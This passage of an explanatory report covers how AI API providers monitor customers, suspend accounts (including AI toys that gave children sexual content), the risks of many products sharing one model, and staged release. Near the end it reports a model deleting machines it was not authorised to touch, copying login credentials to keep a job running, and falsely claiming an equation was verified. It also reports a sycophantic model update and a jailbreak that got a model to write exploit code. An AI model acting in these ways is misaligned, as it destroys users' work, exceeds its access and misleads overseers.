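The provider learns much more about a customer from its API calls than it did at sign-up. It can record everything in a call, from the system prompt to the model's reply, and track how many calls each account makes and when.

The earlier sum for expected harm multiplied the number of uses (n) by the chance of a harmful failure (p) and the average harm (h). A provider has much better information about n than about h:

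| Quantity | What the provider can observe | What it usually cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| n | Calls on each account | How many people each output affects |
| p | Instructions, messages and replies, while it keeps them | Whether someone corrects an error before it does damage |
| h | Hints in the text about the subject and the audience | What happens after the reply leaves its computers |

When the hospital firm's product drafts a letter, the provider can read the doctor's notes and the draft. If the notes give one dose and the letter another, a grading program might catch the error. But the provider can't tell whether the doctor corrected the letter, sent it or threw it away, and it won't learn how the patient is doing. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises customers to give their users an easy way to report problems and to have a person monitor the reports. Those reports go to the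 customer, which may not pass them on to the provider.

A provider can often tell who a product's audience is from the text of its API calls, even if the account details don't show it. A system prompt for a toy might describe the model as a rabbit talking to a three-year-old, and a provider could search for prompts of that kind. That search would miss a toy whose prompt specified only short, cheerful sentences. If a product turns speech into text before calling the model, the provider also loses the most obvious clue, the child's voice.

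OpenAI lets customers label each request with a safety identifier, a code that stays the same for each end user. Customers can create this code by hashing the user's name or e-mail address, which always turns the same input into the same string of characters and is hard to reverse. The provider can then see that several suspicious requests came from one person without learning who that person is.

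OpenAI recommends these identifiers for products with individual users but does not require them. A customer whose visitors do not log in can send a code for each session instead, so someone who returns every day may look like a new person each time. The code also doesn't show the user's age. OpenAI leaves identity checks on end users to its customers, and suggests that they generally require users to register and log in. It adds that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further.

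### From a flagged request to a suspension

OpenAI tells customers in its instructions that it uses a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to rate the risk of their requests. If a customer repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning by e-mail. If the high-risk requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model.

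If OpenAI cut off the hospital firm, every doctor would lose the letter-drafting tool because of what one person typed. With safety identifiers, OpenAI can act against that person alone. It may first hold back a reply while it runs more checks, then release the reply or stop the request before any text appears. If it is highly confident that the user has broken its rules, it blocks the identifier completely.

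OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. If a product has 5 million users and OpenAI wrongly blocks one in 100,000, fifty innocent people lose access and cannot regain it under the same identifier. The customer could restore their access by giving them new identifiers, but a careless or dishonest customer could do the same for someone who had misused the model. OpenAI therefore asks customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

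The restrictions on individual identifiers currently concern suspicious biological or chemical activity, so they could be triggered by an end user who kept asking how to make a dangerous pathogen, but not by a teddy bear discussing sex. OpenAI told PIRG that it also runs classifiers to help prevent people from using its services to harm minors. Customers can also use OpenAI's content filters, but FoloToy, Kumma's maker, told PIRG that it used its own moderation system instead.

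A doctor's request for a medical letter is also unlikely to count as high-risk, because the request is legitimate and the harm comes from a plausible error in the reply, such as a wrong dose. Systems designed to find misuse can therefore work as intended and still miss many failures of ordinary products.

A suspension applies to an account, but the business behind it may find another way to use the model. In March 2026, four months after its suspension, the toymaker FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. According to Landymore, the claim could be false, FoloToy could have opened another account under a different name, or it could be running one of the models whose weights OpenAI has published. Calls would still pass through OpenAI's API only if FoloToy had opened another account, and OpenAI did not clarify which explanation was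 right.

### The Alilo case

The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which Alilo markets for children aged three and up, is a harder case because OpenAI could not find a customer to suspend. Landymore's *Another AI-Powered Children's Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* reports that in December 2025 the toy's stated model was GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

PIRG's researchers needed about twenty minutes of conversation to reach sexual topics with the rabbit, twice as long as with Kumma. One conversation began with the children's programme *Peppa Pig* and ended with a list of sexual fetishes. The rabbit also introduced new sexual concepts unprompted.

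OpenAI told Harding, who covered these tests, that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from the company's domain. A domain is the name a company uses for its website and e-mail addresses. A search for it might find accounts that staff opened with company addresses or traffic from the company's own systems, but it would miss an account in someone else's name.

OpenAI's statement and Alilo's could both be true. A toymaker may buy a complete voice service from a specialist firm that sends requests for many products through its own API account. OpenAI would then see one customer with a lot of traffic. The toymaker could also reach the model through a cloud provider such as Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models under its own contracts. Or an employee or a subsidiary could have opened an account with a different address.

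The label could also be wrong, since a toymaker that switches to a cheaper model may leave the old name on its website. A buyer can't easily check. The toy normally contacts its maker's computers, which then contact the model, so even someone who recorded all the toy's internet traffic might see only the connection to the toymaker.

OpenAI and an outside tester could settle much of this together. The tester would say an odd, prearranged sentence to the rabbit at a known time, repeating it several times in case the toy misheard, and OpenAI would search its traffic for those words. A match would identify the account that sent them. If OpenAI found no match, the result would be harder to interpret, because the calls might have gone through a cloud platform or under an agreement that OpenAI would not keep the text.

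Alilo said in December 2025 that it was carrying out a detailed review. In PIRG's tests of seven AI toys, published in November 2026, Alilo's rabbit again gave sexually explicit answers, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The rabbit also told researchers where to find bleach, batteries, knives and plastic bags. Kumma, by contrast, now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones.

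The FoloToy and Alilo cases show that a provider's power to suspend a customer is of little use until somebody connects the product to an account. Two toys are too few to establish that suspending FoloToy improved its toy, Kumma, or that Alilo escaped correction because OpenAI could not find it. Publicity or a change of model may also have improved Kumma.

Alilo's chatbot costs $4.99 a month, so the company that collects the payments must have some record of the families that pay. That company could warn parents directly, but OpenAI could not, even if the chatbot were using its models.

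Marketplaces have some information that providers lack, because they see how sellers describe finished products. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for children under 16 until independent tests show that they are safe. The coalition had found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site. Many were promoted for children as young as three, although the listings showed age settings of 16 to 18. A provider could search such listings for its models' names, which would take far less work than reading API traffic, but sellers could respond by leaving the names out.

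### Studying the traffic in bulk

A provider can also learn about its customers by studying large numbers of requests together. Anthropic does this in its Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use its Claude models. For the 2026 edition, the company continuously sampled conversations and used software to classify them by task, purpose (work, personal use or coursework) and what Claude produced. It published results for groups, not individual users.

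The most detailed findings concern Anthropic's own products. In Claude's chat service and Cowork, an agent for office tasks, the most common outputs were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%), and guidance (11%). Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. It also rose at weekends in API traffic, but made up a smaller share throughout the week.

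These figures include only API traffic that goes directly through Anthropic, so the index omits what businesses do with Claude through cloud platforms. If hospitals mostly bought access through cloud companies and small software firms bought it directly, medical use would look rarer than it was.

Requests can also change quickly. Around the American tax deadline in mid-April, tax-related requests were about eight times as common as on an average day in May, and they fell sharply on 16 April. A monitoring system that treated every sudden change as suspicious would have flagged these ordinary tax requests.

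The categories describe the type of work better than the harm a bad answer could do. Anthropic compares occupations by matching each task to the job that typically includes it, but it cannot conclusively identify the users' jobs. A pharmacist checking a dose and a parent asking about the same medicine could therefore fall into one category, although the parent may act on a bad answer that the pharmacist can recognise.

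Measures of concentration, such as the share of traffic from the ten most common tasks, can mislead in a similar way. In the earlier example of a billion calls, advice on medicines made up 0.1% of the traffic but, under the high guess, nearly all the expected harm. A chart of common uses would put that advice near the bottom or merge it into a larger group. Researchers often merge small groups to protect privacy, as Anthropic did with occupations in one of its analyses, which makes rare uses even harder to see.

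Anthropic counts a session as automated if the user hands over a task, such as a translation, and then gives little or no further input or returns only to request corrections. The share of automated use therefore does not measure how often a model works without supervision. Anthropic's 2026 analysis of automation covers sessions in its own products but not API use.

The same label would be harder to interpret on an API. The hospital firm's software might send one instruction and receive one letter, which looks fully automated even though a doctor then reads every line. Another customer's software might do the same but post the letter before anyone reads it. The provider would receive nearly identical text from both.

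In Anthropic's comparison of its own products, people making similar requests for the same kind of text delegated very different amounts of the work depending on the product. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article in chat or Cowork had 13 rounds of exchange, while the median session in Claude Code, its coding agent, had a single human prompt.

### Monitoring and confidentiality

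The provider could learn more by keeping and reading more of its customers' traffic, but many customers do not want it to. In March 2023, when OpenAI ended its pre-launch review, it also stopped using API data to improve its services unless a customer agreed. It set a default 30-day limit on keeping the data, with stricter options for some customers. Engadget links the new terms to customers' concerns about privacy and security.

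A provider that promises not to train on the hospital's letters keeps them out of future models, but it could still store them for a month. If it agrees not to retain them at all, it can check each request as it arrives but must then discard it, so nobody can go back to the text later.

The case for keeping records is strongest when someone discovers a failure late. Suppose a hospital finds on 1 December that the letter tool has been confusing two medicines. If the provider has kept the last 30 days of text, it can look for the same error in letters drafted since the start of November, warn other customers and work out when the error began. Without the text, it can only watch for new cases. Records also help the provider detect misuse that is visible only as a pattern, such as a long series of harmless-looking questions whose answers together amount to instructions for an attack.

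The hospital still has good reasons to refuse. Its notes contain diagnoses, and each stored copy is another that could be stolen. The patients never chose the provider, and their consent to treatment does not obviously include letting a software company's staff read about it. Other businesses worry about exposing unreleased products or legal advice. If a provider insisted on reading everything, careful customers might switch to one that read less, which would also make their use harder for anyone to monitor.

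A provider's records may include people who never used its customers' products. Daily Voice reports that two of the toys PIRG tested in 2026, Curio's Grok and Ropet's Kamomo, listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. If a toymaker transcribed this speech and sent it to a model, the provider's records could include visitors and relatives who never spoke to the toy.

A provider can partly reconcile monitoring with privacy. It can count flagged requests without keeping their contents, which is enough to enforce a rule about repeated violations. Hashed identifiers hide a user's e-mail address, but not a patient's name in the text of a request. The customer could also keep the full records and hand over the relevant exchange after an incident. This suits a hospital, which has to keep careful records anyway, but a customer that was misusing the model could delete the records.

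The less a provider sees of the messages, the more it needs to know about the business that sends them. It could reasonably agree not to retain data from a hospital supplier with a verified address, a named person responsible for safety and its own record of incidents, but not from a new account with only an e-mail address and a credit card. Providers already examine some customers more closely before giving them less restricted models, and they could do the same before offering more confidentiality.

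### Counting banned accounts

Providers sometimes announce how many accounts they have banned. Such a figure shows that somebody is enforcing the rules, but it depends on two unknown quantities, the number of accounts that break them and the share that the provider catches. With invented figures, 1,000 bans are compatible with very different situations:

| Share of abusive accounts caught | Abusive accounts in total | Bans | Still active |
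|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,250 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 5% | 20,000 | 1,000 | 19,000 |

If the number of banned accounts doubles from one year to the next, misuse may have doubled, or the provider may have become twice as good at finding it. The number also includes mistaken bans, and one person who opens five accounts in turn can add five to it. Banning an intermediary that serves 300 toymakers adds only one, the same as banning a hobbyist. Product failures that break no rule are not counted.

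A provider could use test accounts to estimate the share of abusive accounts it misses. For example, it could pay outside testers to set up 50 accounts that break the rules in realistic ways, without telling the staff who run the monitoring. If the system caught 10 of them, the detection rate would probably be between 10% and 34%. If the provider had banned 1,000 genuine offenders in the same period, the total number of abusive accounts would be between about 3,000 and 10,000.

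The provider can also estimate the total number of abusive accounts from two separate detection methods, with a calculation that biologists use to count fish in a lake. If one method finds 600 abusive accounts, a second finds 400, and 120 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 600 × 400 ÷ 120, or 2,000. Together, the two methods have found 880 different accounts, so about 1,120 remain undetected.

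That calculation assumes that an account missed by one method is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. In practice, both methods tend to miss the same accounts, for example because their calls arrive through a reseller or because the provider does not retain their text. The estimate of 1,120 would then be too low. Test accounts have a similar weakness if the testers all sign up directly, because the results would not cover a product like Alilo's rabbit, whose maker may have no account with the provider.

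## What happens when many products depend on one model?

All the products built on a provider's API run on the same model, so a fault in it can affect the hospital's letter tool, a toy and a shop's refund assistant on the same day, even though their makers have no connection to each other. The provider would face this risk even if it could identify every product.

### Ten employers and one applicant

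Suppose ten employers use software to screen applications, and each wrongly rejects a qualified applicant 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten reject the same qualified applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. If all ten make the same errors, the probability is one in ten. In both cases, an average of one in ten applications from qualified applicants is wrongly rejected, but shared errors concentrate those rejections on fewer people.

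| Wrong rejections out of ten | Independent errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% of qualified applicants | 90% |
| One | 39% | 0% |
| Two to nine | 26% | 0% |
| All ten | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

Sharing one model means that far more people are never wrongly rejected, but it leaves a tenth of applicants with nowhere else to apply. Clustering didn't change the average in the expected-harm calculation because every failure there did the same amount of harm. Here the harm varies, since one wrong rejection does little damage to somebody with nine other chances, while the tenth in a row may deprive that person of a livelihood.

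A small share of common errors is enough to change the result. Suppose every employer's program misreads the CVs of the same 1% of qualified applicants, and makes independent errors on the rest that bring its total error rate to 10%. About one qualified applicant in 100 is then rejected by all ten employers, 100 million times as many as if all errors were independent.

Products that use the same model don't always make the same error, since a model's answers are partly random. The first column applies if the model rejects each qualified applicant 10% of the time by chance, because ten employers would then get ten independent results. The second column applies if it always rejects the same 10% of qualified applicants. Products also differ because customers add their own instructions, documents and checks.

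### The case against a monoculture

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field of identical crops. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) argue that a shared algorithm can do damage even without a shock like a crop disease.

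In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a program available to both. The program is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

In this example, three candidates would be worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the program does so 59.8% of the time. The values below are calculated from the Mallows model, a standard formula for random rankings in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely.

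| Firms' choices | Average value of the person hired |
|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 6.21 for each firm |
| Only one uses the program | 6.38 for that firm, 6.14 for the other |
| Both use the program | 6.18 for each firm |

A firm gains by using the hiring program whatever its competitor does. Yet when both use it, both hire slightly worse people than if neither did. This happens because the firm that hires second has to take the program's second choice. If it used its own evaluator, it would often get that evaluator's first choice, who is usually a better hire.

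Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the evaluators are, some more accurate program produces this trap. The proof assumes two conditions. One is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is better on average than the second choice on the same list. The other is that the firm that hires second does better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate.

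The loss in the example is only about 0.5%, and it disappears once the program puts the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight limit on the loss in a related hiring market and finds that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there, though it leaves other models of the problem open.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, welfare is the total quality of the people hired, so it doesn't record whether the same candidates lose everywhere. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, study the applicants instead. They speak of a systemic failure when every decision-maker a person deals with fails that person, and they compare the observed rate with the one that independence would predict:

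Ratio = share of people who fail everywhere ÷ (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Each f is one decision-maker's failure rate. Suppose two employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants. If their errors were independent, 1% of applicants would be wrongly rejected by both. If the actual figure is 4%, the ratio is 4. Dividing by the expected rate keeps an accurate set of systems from looking harmless just because failures are rare.

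Human recruiters share prejudices, but the amount of bias varies between firms. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant whom one firm treated unfairly could still get a fair hearing at another. A shared supplier of hiring tools could remove that variation. One such supplier, HireVue, had 700 client companies by 2021.

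In tests on three datasets, systems trained on the same data failed the same individuals more often. Results were mixed for systems that shared a foundation model (a large model that people adapt to many tasks). Their outcomes were more alike when researchers left the model unchanged and trained only a simple final step than when they fine-tuned the whole model. This gives some support to the idea that customers can make their products' errors less alike by modifying the model, but the two models tested, CLIP for images and RoBERTa for text, are much older and smaller than the models providers now sell.

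### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest direct measurement in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took language models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
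|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The comparison with random choice somewhat exaggerates the problem. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even two students who had never met would pick the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. The measure also doesn't show how often both models are wrong.

The differences between pairs of models are more useful to a customer. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The figure was only 2 percentage points higher if they came from the same company. It rose by about 14 points if both models were one standard deviation above average in accuracy, so better models make fewer errors but are more likely to make the same ones.

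One pair of models, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A customer that bought both to get independent answers would have gained almost nothing on these questions.

Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, then used the ratings to simulate hiring by firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all 20 used one model for the same job, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same people. When each firm used a model picked at random, about 20% got none. Using several models therefore prevented most of the exclusions, and some of the applicants still excluded may have been unsuited to the job.

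In a second simulation, each firm could hire one person and each applicant could accept one offer. Applicants who found jobs did best, on average, when all firms used the same model. The favoured applicants received many offers and took the one they liked most, and the firms they turned down filled their posts with people further down their lists. The number of hires hardly depends on how similar the firms' rankings are, so when one applicant is shut out, another is hired, although this doesn't help someone the shared model always ranks last.

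*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different providers. Across 568 questions, the errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means a perfect match. The correlation was 0.78 after removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. If the three models' errors are equally large, a correlation of 0.77 makes the average of their forecasts about as good as the average of 1.2 independent ones.

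The paper contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier work. A surprising event pushes everyone's error in the same direction, so questions with many surprising outcomes would produce high correlations among people too. A fair comparison would need people to answer the same 568 questions.

### Does a different provider restore independence?

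Using a second provider restores some of the independence that products lose by sharing one model. Two providers rarely install the same faulty update, and a customer of both can switch when one service stops. But measurements suggest that the two providers' models will often misread the same CV or accept the same plausible error.

Shared errors matter most to a business that uses one model to check another. Suppose the hospital firm's model writes a wrong dose in one letter out of 1,000, and a second company's model would miss one in ten of those errors if its mistakes were independent. One wrong dose in 10,000 letters would then get past both. But if the doses that mislead the first model also tend to mislead the second, the second might miss six errors in ten. Six wrong doses in 10,000 letters would then get past both, so the second model would still help, but far less than the firm expected.

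Model-based testing has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues used some models to mark the answers of others and found that each judge gave inflated marks to models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The inflation was greatest for models from the judge's own provider or family. The firm can find out how independent its two models are by testing both on letters in which doctors have already marked the errors. A doctor, or a program that compares doses with the patient's record, is likely to make different mistakes from either model.

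### Shared weaknesses and updates

A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model past its safeguards. Someone can search for one in any cheap product and then try it on every other product that uses the same model. If the search costs $10,000 and each successful attack earns $100, an attacker who hits only one product loses $9,900. With 1,000 products on the same model, the attacker could earn $100,000. Filters that customers add to their own products would stop some of these attacks.

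Products that depend on the same model share its weaknesses, but they can also share a fix. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found prompts that got Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and applied it to all users of the model.

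The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for the increase. Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so customers' coding tools could have started behaving differently even though the customers had changed nothing.

The company also proposes a common scale for judging jailbreaks, based on how much ability a technique gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. None of these criteria measures how many products run on the model, although that number affects how much damage one technique could do.

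Replacing a model can unintentionally change many products. In ChatGPT, for example, replies that misstated or invented tool results became about three times as common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If API traffic behaved the same way, a small business that replayed 1,000 requests on both models would see, on average, fewer than one such reply from the old model and about two from the new one, too few to tell that anything had changed. The provider could easily see the difference in a million replies.

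Providers can limit the damage from a bad update by keeping the old version available, so that customers switch at different times. The first to switch may then discover a fault before the rest are exposed to it. But a provider fixing a dangerous security hole can't wait, because each customer left on the old version remains open to attack.

### When the service stops

The arithmetic in the example of the ten employers also applies to outages. Suppose each provider's API is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If a hospital uses ten products that each run on a different provider's API, the outages add up to nearly 90 hours a year, but usually affect one product at a time. If all ten run on the same API, they all fail for the same nine hours, which is harder for staff to work around than losing one tool at a time.

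A second provider protects much better against outages than against errors of judgment. If two services failed independently, each 0.1% of the time, both would be down at once for only about 30 seconds a year. The hospital would see that little downtime only if the second provider could handle thousands of customers switching to it in the same minute, and if the hospital's instructions worked on the other model without new testing.

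Governments can also stop a service. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a US government export-control order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

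The government had learned of the Amazon report. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that all eight other models it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took the model away from every customer and denied attackers little. *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts had called for a reversal by 15 June.

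Mythos 5 returned first, after the Commerce Department cleared it on 26 June for "certain trusted partners" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored it worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also reports its return. Customers who bought access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for those platforms to restore it.

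There is little evidence of what the withdrawal did to customers. The available figures mostly describe Anthropic's business:

- *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the government's restrictions, and later recovered.
- Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which uses the payment company's spending data, finds that 43.5% of US businesses paid Anthropic in July, 1.1 percentage points more than in June.
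- Two months after its release, Fable 5 accounted for 11% of companies' spending on Anthropic, according to Ramp data that Fortune (2026) reported in August.

Ramp's figures don't show customers leaving in large numbers. But a business that lost Fable 5 and went back to an older Claude model would still count as a paying customer, even if its product had stopped working for a week. The 11% share suggests that most spending went to models the order didn't affect, but it dates from after Fable 5 returned, so it can't establish how many products depended on the model in June. None of these figures counts broken products, lost working hours or harmed end users.

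The withdrawal was also only a mild test of how much businesses depended on the model, because few are likely to have rebuilt an important product around it in three days. Those that had could usually return to the model they had used the week before. An order against an older model built into thousands of products would probably have done more damage. Having a second provider doesn't always protect a business from government orders, because a government can restrict several companies at once. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was available only as a limited preview that month.

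### When one model is worth the linked risk

Defenders of a shared model can point to the same facts. A single correction reached everyone who used Fable 5. If 1,000 businesses had each had their own model, each would have had to make the correction itself, and some never would have. A large provider can also do more testing than a toymaker with ten employees could do on its own model. Before the release, Anthropic, the US and British governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards.

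A rough condition shows how much better the shared model has to be. Suppose m products rely either on separate models that fail independently or on one model whose failures hit all of them together. Let p₁ be the failure rate of the separate models and p₂ that of the shared one. Each failure does harm h, and a failure of all the products together does extra harm K. Ignoring the tiny chance that all the separate models fail at once, the expected harm is:

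Separate models: m × p₁ × h

Shared model: p₂ × (m × h + K)

The shared model does less harm when

p₁ ÷ p₂ > 1 + K ÷ (m × h)

Suppose ten employers are hiring, each wrong rejection costs the applicant $1,000, and being rejected by all ten costs another $40,000. The right-hand side is then 1 + 40,000 ÷ 10,000, or 5. If separate models each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants, the shared model must wrongly reject fewer than 2% to be the better choice. This standard is strict because models from different providers share errors, so using separate models would save fewer applicants from being rejected everywhere than the formula assumes.

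For wrong doses in hospital letters, K is close to zero. A patient who receives the wrong dose is no worse off because a patient elsewhere received one too, so a shared model is preferable even if it is only slightly more accurate. For loss of service, K can be large, because hospitals that could normally help each other would all lose the same tools at once.

When a fault keeps doing harm until somebody fixes it, speed of correction matters as much as accuracy. If a provider corrects a shared fault in two weeks and separate businesses would take ten on average, the provider's speed alone offsets the fivefold penalty in the hiring example. Speed helps much less when the first failure is irreversible, such as the loss of a database without a backup. It does not help at all if the provider never learns of the fault, which can easily happen in hiring because an applicant who receives ten rejections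 has no reason to suspect a common cause.

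## Does widening access in stages reduce the risk?

A fault in a shared model does less damage if someone finds it while few customers have the model. This is the main reason for staged release, in which a provider widens access in steps and decides at each one whether to continue, change something or stop. Partnership on AI recommends limited releases first for the most advanced models. It also advises companies to forecast a model's abilities and likely effects before building it, and to adapt the release to what they learn. It calls the practice "less-explored".

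While a stage lasts, a failure can reach fewer people. That saving is temporary, because an uncorrected fault reaches everyone else later. For a lasting reduction, four premises have to hold:

1. Early users run into the failures that will matter later.
2. The provider notices them.
3. The provider can correct the fault or stop the release.
4. The provider does so even when waiting costs it money.

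If each premise has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones hold, the stage prevents a given failure 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If early users have only a 30% chance of encountering the failure, the figure drops to 15%.

Whether the wait is worthwhile can depend on that difference. For example, a new model might have a one in ten chance of a fault that would cost $50 million after full release, and a two-week stage might delay benefits worth $1.3 million (all invented figures). Preventing 41% of the expected harm would save about $2 million, more than the delay costs, but preventing 15% would save less than $800,000.

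### Do early users meet the failures that matter?

OpenAI first offered GPT-3 in a private beta, a trial for invited users, and did the same with InstructGPT, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. It also ran pilots that each tested a single new use. In one pilot with a small number of customers, limits on length hardly affected rule-breaking.

The pilot's small scale let OpenAI test its belief about length limits with real customers, and OpenAI changed its mind. But customers who know that the provider is watching them may break few rules with or without such limits. OpenAI didn't publish the number of customers or the violation rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits were useless in general or only unnecessary for well-behaved partners.

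Partners usually differ from later customers in ways that affect risk. A provider tends to invite established firms that it trusts, with engineers who can report a fault clearly, so a toymaker with ten employees probably won't be invited. Someone who wants to send spam for dubious medical products probably won't apply. The rule of three limits what a pilot can show about rare failures, but a partner preview can have too little variety even when it has plenty of calls.

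The next table gives the chance that a preview contains no product of a particular kind, if the provider picks its partners at random from all future customers.

| Share of later products | 20 partners | 200 partners | 2,000 partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 36% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 13% | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 82% | 14% |

If one product in 100 were for children, 20 randomly chosen partners would probably include no one making such a product. Choosing partners for their experience in computer security would make them even less representative of later customers. The provider could invite a few toymakers, but it could only make this kind of correction for products it had thought of.

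### Does the provider notice? The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well.

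The A/B test used ordinary ChatGPT users, who probably resembled the wider public much better than chosen partners would have. The trial failed at the second premise. Flattered users may well press the thumbs-up button, so a worse fault could produce a better score, and testing ten times as many users would only have made the misleading result more precise. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, so OpenAI had trained the model partly to please users before testing whether it did.

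OpenAI released and withdrew the update in about five days. It started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. It began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours. However, restoring an older model cannot undo decisions that people have already made on the newer model's advice.

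An API provider might take longer to notice such a fault. ChatGPT users complained in public about a product they knew was OpenAI's, but a doctor who dislikes the tone of a drafted letter will complain to the hospital firm, if they complain at all. OpenAI said afterwards that it would block launches over qualitative concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add a test phase with volunteer users.

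### Can it correct the fault, and will it?

A provider can change a system prompt or restore an old model within days, but other faults are harder to fix. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that it had originally regarded GPT-3 as an internal research project and had filtered toxic text out of its training data less aggressively than it otherwise might have. It put more work into filtering the data for later models. If a beta reveals such a problem, the provider can only mask it with filters or retrain the model. Detecting misuse was also not always enough to stop it quickly, because OpenAI had no clear policy on some kinds of misuse.

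Providers face strong commercial pressure to keep moving. GPT-5.5 came out six weeks after GPT-5.4, and Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, takes this as a sign of how fiercely the leading companies compete for business customers. At that pace, a two-week stage takes a third of the time between models. This doesn't establish that OpenAI has cut a stage short, and in explaining its GPT-4o decision, OpenAI mentioned users' reactions, not competitors. But the pressure gives a provider a reason to read mixed evidence favourably.

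A provider can also notice a failure and decide it is acceptable. For example, OpenAI had forecast a rise in unwelcome actions by GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rise appeared in its own staff's use before the public release. In one of three cases OpenAI describes, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on shared hardware). The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the work running on them and deleted working copies of code. In another, it copied stored login credentials to a different machine to keep a job running. In the third, it wrote in a research draft that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was untrue.

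OpenAI released the model anyway. It judged that such behaviour was rare in absolute terms, advised people to supervise the coding agent, particularly on long tasks, and made the problem a major focus of research for future models. That may have been reasonable. Staff often ran the model at its highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI suspects contributed to the behaviour, so most customers might see less of it. But a reader who knows only that the rate was "low" can't tell whether it met a limit OpenAI had set in advance.

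### The GPT-5.6 preview

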